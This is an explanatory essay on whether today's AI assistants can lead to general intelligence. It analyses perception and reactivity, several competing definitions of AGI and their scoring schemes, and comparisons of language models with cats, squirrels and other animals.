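# Can Today's AI Assistants Lead to General Intelligence? Judging the Argument from Perception and Reaction

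## What an AI assistant is, and what perception and reactivity mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Many critics believe such assistants cannot lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across a wide range of abilities. They argue that an assistant, unlike even a cat, does not perceive the world around it or react to what happens there.

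Some people in the industry think AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president Greg Brockman told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman and the critics disagree partly because people use "assistant", "perceive" and "react" to mean quite different things. The example of a small kitchen accident shows how these meanings differ.

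Suppose someone at the stove, with their phone propped against the wall, asks an assistant for a schnitzel recipe. While the assistant is answering, the oil in the pan catches fire. A friend in the kitchen would shout, but a typical assistant would continue with the recipe because of how it works.

### How an assistant produces an answer

The core of a current assistant is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that its developer first trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, then trained further on tasks and feedback. The pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. When the cook types the question, software splits it into tokens and sends the sequence to the model. Pictures and sound also reach the model as tokens. The developer guide *multimodal inputs* describes a model that accepts images as the same network with added adapters,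 which turn a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture into roughly 1,000 to 3,000 tokens.

The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. If the sequence so far is *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the output is the distribution P(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The software picks a token from that distribution, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the recipe. Before the visible answer, the leading models also write reasoning tokens, which serve as working notes and take time to produce like any other tokens.

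Training leaves gaps in what a model knows, at least about events after it ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's page for developers, gives April 30, 2026 as the date where its knowledge ends, so the model has to receive this morning's price of veal as input. To get it, the model writes a tool call, which is output in a fixed format that names a program and what the program should work on. Here the program is a web search. The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness, the ordinary software around the model, recognises the format, runs the search and appends the result to the sequence as more tokens. The model continues from there and may make another call. OpenAI's page lists web search, file search, a command line and "computer use" among the tools for GPT-6 Astra. In computer use, the calls are clicks and keystrokes, and the result is typically a screenshot.

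This loop has two consequences that matter in the kitchen. First, the model computes nothing between requests. If the cook types nothing for ten minutes, no background process monitors the kitchen during that time. Second, once the model starts answering, it ordinarily works only from the tokens that the harness sent at the start and its own output. If the oil ignites when the model is halfway through the list of ingredients, the model receives no information about the fire until the harness adds it to the sequence.

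### Model, product and agent

GPT-6 Astra is a model, meaning a neural network. ChatGPT is a product that combines a model with an interface, standing instructions, a choice of tools, and rules about when the model runs. An agent, as AI companies now use the word, is a model whose harness keeps it acting and responding to the results in pursuit of a goal, sometimes for hours, without a person approving each step. The same model can be used in both products and agents. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the successor models of November 2026 came out simultaneously in ChatGPT Work, in the coding tool Codex, and in the developer API, the interface through which other companies build a model into their own software.

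The harness around a model affects how well it performs. In a footnote to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI warns that its test results may differ slightly from what ChatGPT produces because the instructions and available tools differ. OpenAI also reworked the Codex harness for the launch, and it credits the new harness and model together with finishing tasks on a web-browsing test 1.9 times as fast as before. So a score quoted for "the model" is nearly always a score for the model in a particular harness.

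Critics who object that a language model cannot see and has no clock usually mean the model by itself, and they are right about a text-only model. Defenders tend to respond with the example of an agent that reads a screen and clicks through a form. They are also right, but the two sides have not yet disagreed because they are describing different systems.

A request-and-reply product will stay silent through the pan fire whatever model is inside it. Suppose a human chef took the model's place, sitting in a sealed room, receiving typed questions on slips of paper and passing typed answers back out. The chef would also write out a schnitzel recipe while the kitchen burned, because the room cuts the chef off from the kitchen, and nobody would conclude that chefs cannot perceive fire. Many people seem to have this kind of silence in mind when they say that ChatGPT does not notice anything. It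 is weak evidence about the model, because an engineer can change the product without changing the model.

### Perception and reactivity

For the purpose of judging machines, perception means extracting usable information about the surroundings from sensory input such as pixels or sound. A model guiding someone through a recipe perceives a fire in the pan if the picture changes what the model can do, for example by letting it answer correctly whether something is burning or interrupt the recipe. A phone camera that only records the flames doesn't perceive them, because the recording by itself has no further effect. This definition leaves open whether the model has any experience of seeing.

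Reactivity means responding to changes in the surroundings soon enough for the response to matter. Computer scientists have asked this of software for decades. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, surveyed a field that had no agreed definition of its central term, and they worried that "agent" might turn into mere noise. They therefore set down a "weak notion" of agency that they thought relatively uncontentious. On this notion an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties:

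- autonomy: it operates without the direct intervention of people and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of shared language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds "in a timely fashion" to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not only respond.

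An assistant that can hold a conversation has more social ability than any system people could build in 1995. An agent that works through a long coding job alone has a good deal of autonomy. The critics' argument is about reactivity, which on this definition includes perception, since a system can hardly respond to a change it can't detect.

Wooldridge and Jennings allowed the environment to be the physical world, a user behind a graphical interface, a collection of other agents, the Internet, or all of these together. One of their examples is the "softbot", a software robot that Etzioni and colleagues had described the year before. Its effectors are commands that change something, such as the Unix command for moving a file, and its sensors are commands that return information, such as the one that lists a folder's contents. A modern assistant with a command-line tool works in much the same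 way. A critic who insists that only the physical world counts needs an argument that the 1995 definition does not supply.

The survey sets a stricter requirement for timing. Most AI of that period reasoned with explicit symbols, and Wooldridge and Jennings named two problems with building agents this way. The builder had to translate the real world into an adequate description "in time for that description to be useful", and then had to get the agent to reason with the description in time for the results to be useful. Learned tokens have since replaced most hand-made symbols, but the description and the reasoning must still be finished in time to be useful.

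In the kitchen one can write the deadline as a sum. Say the cook has *T* seconds before the flames reach the cupboard. The harness takes a picture every *s* seconds, so up to *s* seconds can pass before the fire shows in any input. Sending the picture takes *n* seconds, the model needs *m* seconds to process it and produce a warning, and speaking the warning aloud takes *v*. In the worst case the assistant is reactive enough for this fire only if

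*s* + *n* + *m* + *v* < *T*.

In an invented example where *T* is 30 seconds, a picture every 20 seconds plus 15 seconds of model time is too slow for the cook, although either delay alone would be short enough. Separating the two delays also helps identify the cause. Somebody chose the interval *s* for the harness, so a different model would not shorten it. The time *m* depends mostly on the model, the hardware it runs on, and how long it reasons before it answers.

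### Reflex, speed and initiative

A reflex is a fixed response to a fixed trigger. A smoke alarm has one. It may well respond to an oil fire sooner than any language model, but it makes the same noise over burnt toast. Reactivity in the fuller sense includes responses that fit the situation, such as putting a lid on burning oil or opening a window when toast burns.

Designers in the 1990s combined the two. Wooldridge and Jennings describe hybrid systems in which a component for quick reactions runs beside a slower one that plans, and the quick one often takes priority. In Ferguson's TouringMachines, from a 1992 doctoral thesis, a layer of simple situation-and-action rules handles events that come too fast for the planning layer. A company could build a kitchen assistant this way now by connecting the smoke alarm to the harness, so that the alarm interrupts the recipe and starts a new request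 with the words "smoke alarm sounding" and a new photograph. That product would react to the fire even if the model inside were rather slow. How much the model contributes to that reaction is debatable, and a critic could reasonably argue that it was the alarm that detected the fire.

Fast computation is also different from reactivity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly. The cook would get the recipe sooner, but the assistant still couldn't see the fire unless a new picture arrived. Extra speed helps only when *m* is what makes the warning late. A slow system can also be reactive if its surroundings change slowly. An agent that checks a bowl of dough every half hour and reports when the dough has risen reacts quickly enough.

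Much of what assistants do well takes place in turn-based environments, which don't change until the system has chosen its action. A contract, for example, stays the same while a model reads it. A real-time environment, such as a kitchen, keeps changing while the system computes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a desktop computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. That pace is useful for office work, where the screen mostly stays the same until the model acts, but it is far too slow for responding to a fire.

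People also confuse reactivity with acting unasked, which is closer to what Wooldridge and Jennings called pro-activeness. An assistant that sends "check the oven" after twenty minutes acts without a fresh request, but it needs only a timer. If the cook has said "tell me when the oil starts to smoke", the warning is a reaction, even though the cook asked for it. An assistant would show initiative in the full sense if it asked whether there was a lid within reach before the stove was even on, because nothing in the kitchen would have changed yet. To shout "fire" as the friend does, an assistant would need perception, good timing and permission to speak unprompted, and it lacks that permission in a request-and-reply product.

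Some products have begun to loosen that rule. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex, can ask the user a question and keep working on whatever does not depend on the answer. If the user does not reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate and waits before consequential decisions. It also takes in new instructions during a task, which earlier models sometimes mistook for a whole new goal. This is a modest form of reactivity, towards a user and inside software.

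### When the model itself fails

Suppose the cook attaches a photograph to the recipe question, and it plainly shows the flames. The model now has evidence of the fire, so lack of input no longer excuses a reply about breadcrumbs. Asking the model what is in the pan can show why it failed. If it answers "oil", perception failed. If it answers "burning oil", it had extracted the information but not used it, which looks more like poor judgment, or like training that rewarded sticking to the question. If the model instead spots the fire at once and recommends a jug of water, its perception and timing are fine, but its advice is dangerous because water makes burning oil flare up and spread.

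A failure of reactivity lies in the model itself only if pictures also arrive often enough and the product allows the model to interrupt. If the warning still comes two minutes late because the model first worked through a long chain of reasoning, the critics have the kind of case they need.

The leading assistants a cook could use in December 2026 differ more in the input they accept than their similar chat windows suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, accepts text and images and answers in text, with no support for audio or video, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra* in the software directory TrustList. A developer can still build a voice assistant on such a model by adding a speech-to-text program, but a program that passes on only words will leave out sounds such as crackling oil or a beeping alarm. Anthropic reports gains in vision for Claude Fable 5.2, along with achievements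 that have little to do with perception, such as formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Google's main models accept more types of input. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists text, images, video and audio as input for Gemini 4 Neon, with text as output. But a video file is a finished recording, so a model that receives one can describe how a fire started, possibly very well, only after the fire is over.

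The product closest to the friend in the kitchen is Gemini 4 Live, which Google released on December 2, 2026 for spoken conversation. It accepts audio, images, video and text and replies in speech or text, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, a summary of Google's documentation. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) lists "proactive video" among its features, which suggests that the model can comment on what the camera shows without waiting for a question. If the feature works as its name implies, the pan fire is no longer a case that every assistant fails by design. TrustList reports that Gemini 4 Live is based mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous generation, with some abilities from the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen. It is therefore a different model from the one Google sells as Gemini 4 Neon, and we can learn little about one by testing the other.

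## Stating the argument so that it can be checked

The case against assistants has a simple structure. Let X stand for whatever capacity the critic finds missing, such as seeing the fire in the pan or shouting a warning in time. The argument then runs:

1. General intelligence requires X.
2. AI assistants lack X.
3. No development that starts from assistants will supply X.

Therefore, assistants are not a viable path to general intelligence.

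The conclusion follows only if X means the same thing in every line, and in conversation it often doesn't. If X means "some information about the surroundings", general intelligence plausibly requires it, but an assistant that accepts photographs already has it. If X means "the agility of a cat on a crowded worktop", no chatbot has it, but neither does a person with paralysis from the neck down, and nobody concludes that this person lacks general intelligence. A critic who uses the loose meaning in premise 1 and the strict one in premise 2 can make both premises sound true without showing anything about assistants.

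### What evidence each premise needs

Premise 1, that general intelligence requires X, can be true in two ways. X may be part of what "general intelligence" means, as having three sides is part of being a triangle. Or X may be needed to acquire general intelligence, as practice is needed to learn to play the violin well but is not part of playing well. Definitions can settle the first kind of requirement, but the second calls for evidence about how minds and models learn. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, separates the two. It says that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but should not be a prerequisite for AGI. It also allows that a system might need a body to build up the world knowledge behind some purely mental tasks, which would make a body critical to some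 paths to AGI.

Checking premise 2, that assistants lack X, requires measurement. Each result applies to one model in one harness on one date, and can be outdated within months. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports that every leading model scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, when the benchmark launched in 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

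Premise 3 is a forecast that X will stay missing whatever engineers might do to an assistant. It needs a supporting reason, such as a limit in the network's design, a trend across models that has flattened out, or a kind of training data that nobody can collect.

Premise 2 is also redundant, because premise 3 implies it. Leaving an assistant exactly as it is counts as a development of zero steps, so if no development supplies X, today's assistants lack it. The conclusion therefore follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. Finding X in one of today's assistants would defeat the whole argument, but if a test shows that an assistant lacks X, the critic must still show that no development would supply it.

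Yet people who make the argument in public usually focus on that hurdle. For example, someone posts a screenshot of a chatbot misreading a clock and concludes that language models are a dead end. The screenshot is decent evidence that this chatbot reads clocks badly, but it is very little evidence that next year's model will fail too, and no evidence that general intelligence requires reading clocks.

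Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, are unusual in arguing openly for premise 1. By embodiment they mean engaging with an environment through sensing and movement. One of their arguments is that even abstract planning depends on physical facts. For example, a planner cannot find a feasible route through a building without considering headroom and how much weight the floor can bear. They also consider the objection that steering and motor control belong to robotics, and that AGI concerns only high-level learning, planning and reasoning. They reply that the same argument could also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract reasoning, and that earlier AI research had already oversimplified its problems in this way.

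That reply has some force against people who define every inconvenient ability out of AGI. But a planner can account for headroom if someone gives it the measurements, so the example shows a need for information more than for a body. Tan and Jaiswal also argue that an AI would not fully convince most discerning researchers until it had successfully controlled a robot in live, uncontrolled conditions for a long time. They may well be right, but a machine could have an ability before anyone accepted the proof, so convincing researchers is a different matter from meeting the requirements for intelligence. Their definition also allows the environment to be virtual, so one could argue that an agent operating a desktop through screenshots and clicks is already embodied.

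### Four meanings of "viable path"

The conclusion is also ambiguous. Someone who calls assistants a viable path to AGI may mean any of four things, and refuting one of them may not refute the others.

The boldest claim is that the current product is nearly AGI. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to rebut it, with no prediction needed, provided that the missing X is a major gap and not a detail.

A more cautious defender expects scaling to lead to general intelligence. The developer keeps the same kind of training and adds data, computing power and a larger network. To counter this, the critic needs evidence that X does not improve with scale. Vision scores or reaction times across several generations of models would help show whether it does, but one bad score would not.

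Many engineers would instead keep the language model at the core and add parts, such as a live video feed, a lasting memory, a robot, or a fast layer for emergencies like the smoke alarm in the kitchen. It is then hard to say whether the model or the whole system is being judged. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the inner workings and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that, awkwardly, a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

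A critic can object, as with the smoke alarm, that the added parts, rather than the language model, do the perceiving and reacting. That objection matters to someone choosing between funding language models and funding a rival design, but someone who wants to know when AGI will arrive has no reason to care which parts do it.

Defenders sometimes go further and say that the raw intelligence already exists and only the scaffolding around the model remains to be built. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd answers that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that getting the scaffolding right is a big part of the challenge anyway. Until someone builds it, nobody has AGI. This is a good answer to the claim that the present product is nearly AGI, but it doesn't address the claim that assistants with added parts will become AGI, since that claim allows that the parts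 are not yet built.

Finally, assistants might help people build a different system that has general intelligence. A coding agent could write and debug the training software for a robot that learns from video without needing fast perception itself. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use "Recursive AI" for an AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without people, and they list it among the types that could arrive before or after AGI. Todd likewise thinks that AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. On this meaning of "lead to", assistants could lead to general intelligence even if it requires X and they never have X. To rule that out, a critic would have to show that assistants are poor research tools, and comparisons with cats have almost no bearing on that.

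### How definitions of AGI treat perception and speed

Whether premise 1 is true by definition depends on how general intelligence is defined. Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions of AGI before proposing their own, which has two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is how many tasks it can do that well. A system is "Competent AGI", the level they think fits most earlier ideas of AGI, if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 they placed ChatGPT one level lower, at "Emerging AGI".

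On this definition, perception and speed matter only for the tasks that need them. Morris and colleagues also judge a system by what it could do rather than by what its owner has deployed. An assistant that could warn of a pan fire, but has no permission to speak unprompted, would presumably get credit for the ability. One of the nine definitions they reviewed, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, comes with five test tasks, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. They point out that this task requires a robot.

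Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by statistical analysis of more than a century of ability tests. They test ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. Mathematics, literacy and general knowledge draw heavily on schooling. Three more abilities concern memory: working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. The other four are reasoning about unfamiliar problems, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

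The AGI list deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, so that it measures the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares its ten abilities with a list of sixteen by Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers. McGrew's list includes smell, touch and psychomotor ability, and the AGI list drops six of its physical or sensory abilities. The AGI list does keep reaction time. One of its ten speed tests measures how fast a system responds to a single expected signal, and another measures how fast it chooses the right response to one of several possible signals.

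The scores published in October 2025 are 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading models of 2023 and 2025. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes 58% for GPT-5, but the ten published scores add up to 57. GPT-5 got 10 out of 10 in mathematics, 6 in auditory processing, 4 in visual processing and 3 in speed. All three speed points came from reading, writing and arithmetic, and it scored zero on both kinds of reaction time.

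The critics get some support from where GPT-5 lost its other 43 points. It lost 17 in vision, hearing and speed. The 6 it lost in working memory were all on tests that involve sounds, images or a mixture of inputs. So a little over half of the shortfall involved perception or speed. The largest single loss, though, was all 10 points for storing new long-term memories, which has little to do with either.

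In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, expects the remaining gaps to close. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that closing them will mostly take business-as-usual research and engineering, and so in effect denies premise 3. Khoja later estimated a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

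A total score can also hide the weakness a critic cares about. With equal weights, a system that scores zero on the reaction-time tests loses two points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, raises the same objection about memory, asking whether a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent at all. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a simple sum can obscure a failure in a bottleneck ability, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

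Burnell and colleagues, who also worked at Google DeepMind, divide cognition into ten faculties and compare a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They do not combine the results into a single score. Perception is one of the faculties, and on their account a system that lags behind people in any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This supports premise 1 for perception, but only in a weak form, because they count text as a kind of perception for machines and add that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They place control of a body under another faculty, "generation", along with speech and computer control.

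They cover reactivity under both attention and response speed. The faculty of attention includes noticing unexpected changes that call for a response, which a request-and-reply product can hardly do while it is writing a reply. Response speed is not one of the ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want evaluators to measure it for every faculty. They give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify hazards quickly as well as correctly.

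ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The idea goes back to François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which treats skill as the output of intelligence, and intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. People can learn to catch a falling glass, so read literally, ARC Prize's definition requires sight, quick reactions and perhaps hands. The test requires much less. Its games are turn-based, and ARC Prize measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs, so thinking slowly does not lower the score.

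OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", as quoted by Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Much paid work needs eyes and hands, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robots, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021.

At the far end from the charter, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) cites evidence that the body is central to human cognition and gives sensing and movement half of the marks for generality. If *C* is the average score on the cognitive domains and *S* is the score for the sensory and motor domain, each between 0 and 1, then generality is

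*G* = 0.5 *C* + 0.5 *S*.

### One system under six definitions

A hypothetical assistant solves written problems as well as any expert, but it sees poorly, reacts slowly and has no body. It gets GPT-5's old marks for vision (4 out of 10) and speed (3 out of 10), and full marks for the other eight abilities in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. The full marks are generous, since poor vision would probably weaken its visual memory too.

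| Definition | How weak vision and slow reactions count | Result for the imagined system |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Only through non-physical tasks that need them | Could be "Competent AGI" if it matches skilled adults on most tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 13 points lost out of 100 | 87%, so not AGI |
| Burnell and colleagues | Vision counts within perception; speed is a separate measurement | Short of human generality if its perception score is below the human median |
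| ARC Prize | Both count if "any skill" includes fast visual skills | Not AGI on a literal reading; otherwise the marks don't settle it, because they don't show how efficiently it learns |
| OpenAI's charter | By the share of valuable work that needs them | Depends on whether physical jobs count |
| *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* | Through visual reasoning and half of the total | About 0.44 out of 1 |

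The last figure is based on full marks in quantitative, fluid and verbal reasoning, half marks in visual reasoning, and zero in sensing and movement. These scores give *C* = 0.875, *S* = 0 and *G* = 0.4375.

The system is the same in every row. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) ran a similar exercise on the claim that current AI is AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on human ability tests or learning efficiency, and the result under economic definitions was unclear without data on how far AI replaces workers. One person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts warrant some caution, but it would be hard to attribute the differences among them to the scoring alone.

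A critic can therefore make premise 1 true by choosing a definition of AGI that includes X, but this weakens the conclusion. If AGI means scoring 100% on a test that measures reaction time, then a system that reacts slowly is not AGI, though it might still do research, run a company or cause harm. To reach a stronger conclusion, the critic has to argue that those abilities also depend on X.

### The dispute of 2026

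Greg Brockman closed a September press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", which sounded like a claim that the present product is AGI. According to Axios, however, Brockman left it to users to decide whether the model meets the definition, and Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, notes that the company was not officially calling it AGI. Brockman tied the new era to computer use and said that AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of one big moment (Fortune, 2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

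A spiritual concept of AGI is hard to refute with a reaction-time test. If Brockman had committed to the charter's definition, a critic could at least have asked how many jobs require noticing a fire. ARC Prize, which had a fixed definition, reached a different verdict. Its staff called GPT-6 Astra's results a major milestone but did not claim that the model is AGI, because the games have a narrow format and fixed rules, unlike the real world. Earlier in the year, Todd had also answered no after considering four definitions, and listed piloting a drone among the things assistants could not do. That list predates GPT-6 Astra, so each item needs to be tested again before anyone reuses it.

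In July the machine-learning researchers Andrew Gordon Wilson and Yann LeCun disagreed about whether skill at solving problems on paper is enough for general intelligence. Their disagreement concerns premise 1. Another mathematical proof by an AI would not settle it, because both sides could accept the proof and still disagree about whether general intelligence also requires something that no written problem tests.

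### A checklist for new versions of the claim

New versions appear whenever a model fails at something that looks easy. These questions help to take one apart:

1. What exactly is X? "It doesn't understand the world" is too vague to test. "It can't report a fire within ten seconds of the first flame on camera" is not.
2. Does X keep the same meaning when the critic moves from what intelligence requires to what assistants lack?
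3. Which definition of AGI does the claim use? Aguilera Briones suggests asking which humans it takes for comparison, at which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. It is also worth asking who wrote the definition and whether they profit from the answer.
4. Is X part of that definition, or does the critic think that a system needs X in order to learn everything else?
5. Which model failed, in which harness, and when? Did it receive the input it needed, and was it allowed to respond?
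6. What does "path" mean here: the product as it stands, more of the same training, the same model with added parts, or a tool for building something different?
7. What reason does the critic give for thinking that X will stay missing, apart from the fact that it is missing now?

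## Comparing assistants with cats, squirrels and other animals

People who think that assistants lack something essential often name an animal instead of the missing capacity X. A cat can judge the jump from a kitchen worktop to the fridge, remember where the butter was and run from a sudden flame, all without having read anything. The comparison is vivid but leaves X undefined, and the researchers who made the best-known comparisons had different capacities in mind.

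### What each comparison asserts

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on the networks behind modern computer vision, has compared language models with at least three animals. In the months after GPT-4 came out, he said they were not even as smart as dogs because most human knowledge has little to do with language, according to ZDNET's *LLMs aren't even as smart as dogs, says Meta's AI chief scientist*. In 2024, a departing OpenAI researcher urged people to work out how to control machines much smarter than us. LeCun replied that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. By July 2026, he was making the comparison with a laboratory rat. Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026), which summarises a BBC interview, reports his view that ChatGPT, Claude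 and Gemini are useful but are not a route even to animal-level intelligence.

LeCun has compared AI with smaller animals as the models have improved, but his reason has hardly changed. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling current systems "completely helpless" in the physical world because almost none of them can predict the outcome of their own actions. He wants a world model, a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A planner can then try out actions in the model before taking one. The ability he considers missing is therefore foresight about physical consequences, not agility or fast reflexes. He also has a stake in the answer, since his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build such models.

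His example in the BBC interview is a pen standing on its tip. A toddler knows that the pen will fall and that nobody can tell which way, while a language model would supposedly pick one direction. This is a weak example against an assistant, because a language model can produce "there is no way to know" as easily as "to the left", as anyone can check by asking one. The pen is more of a problem for a program that generates a video of the fall, since the pen in the video must land somewhere.

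Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from trial, error and reward), chose the squirrel because it learns without being shown what to do. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that children learn partly by imitation and that school resembles a model's training. Sutton answered that animals never learn from examples of the correct action. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said, yet they learn all about the world by trying things and seeing what happens. He thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as "a small veneer" on top.

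Sutton's X is therefore continual learning from the consequences of one's own actions. An assistant could spot every pan fire in time and still fall short of the squirrel by this standard if it learned nothing from its false alarms.

Patel objected that no squirrel has gone to the moon or made a semiconductor, so whatever sets people apart must matter a great deal. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this account but still called imitation a small thing on top of trial and error. Most of what the AGI definitions in the previous section cover, such as mathematics and literacy, belongs to the part that squirrels lack, even if that part may be a small share of the brain's machinery. More recently, according to Sequoia Capital's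 *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton has put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is more than a small addition.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, replied in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that he doubts animals start from scratch. A zebra foal can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it could not do if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution has already provided most of the ability. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they train a network to imitate human documents from the internet and then let it learn from rewards. Karpathy calls the first stage "our crappy evolution" and its products "ghosts", because they are imperfect replicas of what people have written. He thinks further training might make the ghosts more like animals, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds and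 still change the world.

Karpathy argues against the assumption that machines must become intelligent in the way animals did. He does not say that assistants have what squirrels have, and he expects animals to supply ideas that assistants still lack, such as curiosity.

In *Andrej Karpathy*, the interview that followed in October 2025, Patel pointed out a gap in Karpathy's analogy between training and evolution. A trained network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, hold its knowledge directly, but a genome is far too small to list the connections in a brain. A mammal's genome has roughly three billion letters of two bits each, or about 6 billion bits. If a cat has 1.6 trillion connections between neurons, as LeCun estimates, that leaves one bit for about every 270 connections. Evolution must therefore pass on something more like rules for growing a brain and learning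 with it. Karpathy agreed that some dramatic compression takes place. He replied that training on documents both stores knowledge and builds general circuits for picking up new patterns. On his account, the second of these is what resembles evolution, and too much stored knowledge may even hold the models back.

### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun has also put numbers on the cat, and Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes them. He gives a cat's brain about 800 million neurons and multiplies by 2,000 to get the number of synapses, the connections between neurons:

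800 million × 2,000 = 1.6 trillion.

LeCun treated a synapse as the equivalent of a parameter. GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters. GPT-4 reportedly combined eight models of 220 billion each, or 1.76 trillion in total, though OpenAI never confirmed this. LeCun argued that the largest language models were therefore already about the size of a cat's brain but not as smart as a cat, and concluded that they must lack something "conceptually big".

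The neuron figure is too low by the best count available. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, dissolved brain tissue in detergent, stained the cell nuclei and counted those that belonged to neurons. They found about 1,215 million neurons in a cat, leaving out the olfactory bulb, which handles smell. They counted half the brain of a single cat and doubled the result. About 943 million neurons, or 78%, were in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. The cerebral cortex, which handles much of perception and planning, had 250 million.

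The multiplier is rougher still. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells that receive only about four inputs each, while one of its large Purkinje cells can receive more than a hundred thousand. Estimates for the cortex often run to several thousand synapses per neuron. The total changes a good deal with these choices:

| Neurons counted | Synapses per neuron | Total synapses |
|---|---|---|
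| LeCun's figure, 800 million | 2,000 | 1.6 trillion |
| Measured whole brain, 1,215 million | 2,000 | 2.4 trillion |
| Measured cortex, 250 million | 2,000 | 0.5 trillion |
| Measured cortex, 250 million | 8,000 | 2.0 trillion |

GPT-4's reported 1.76 trillion parameters fall inside this range, so the comparison holds as a rough order of magnitude, which is all LeCun needs.

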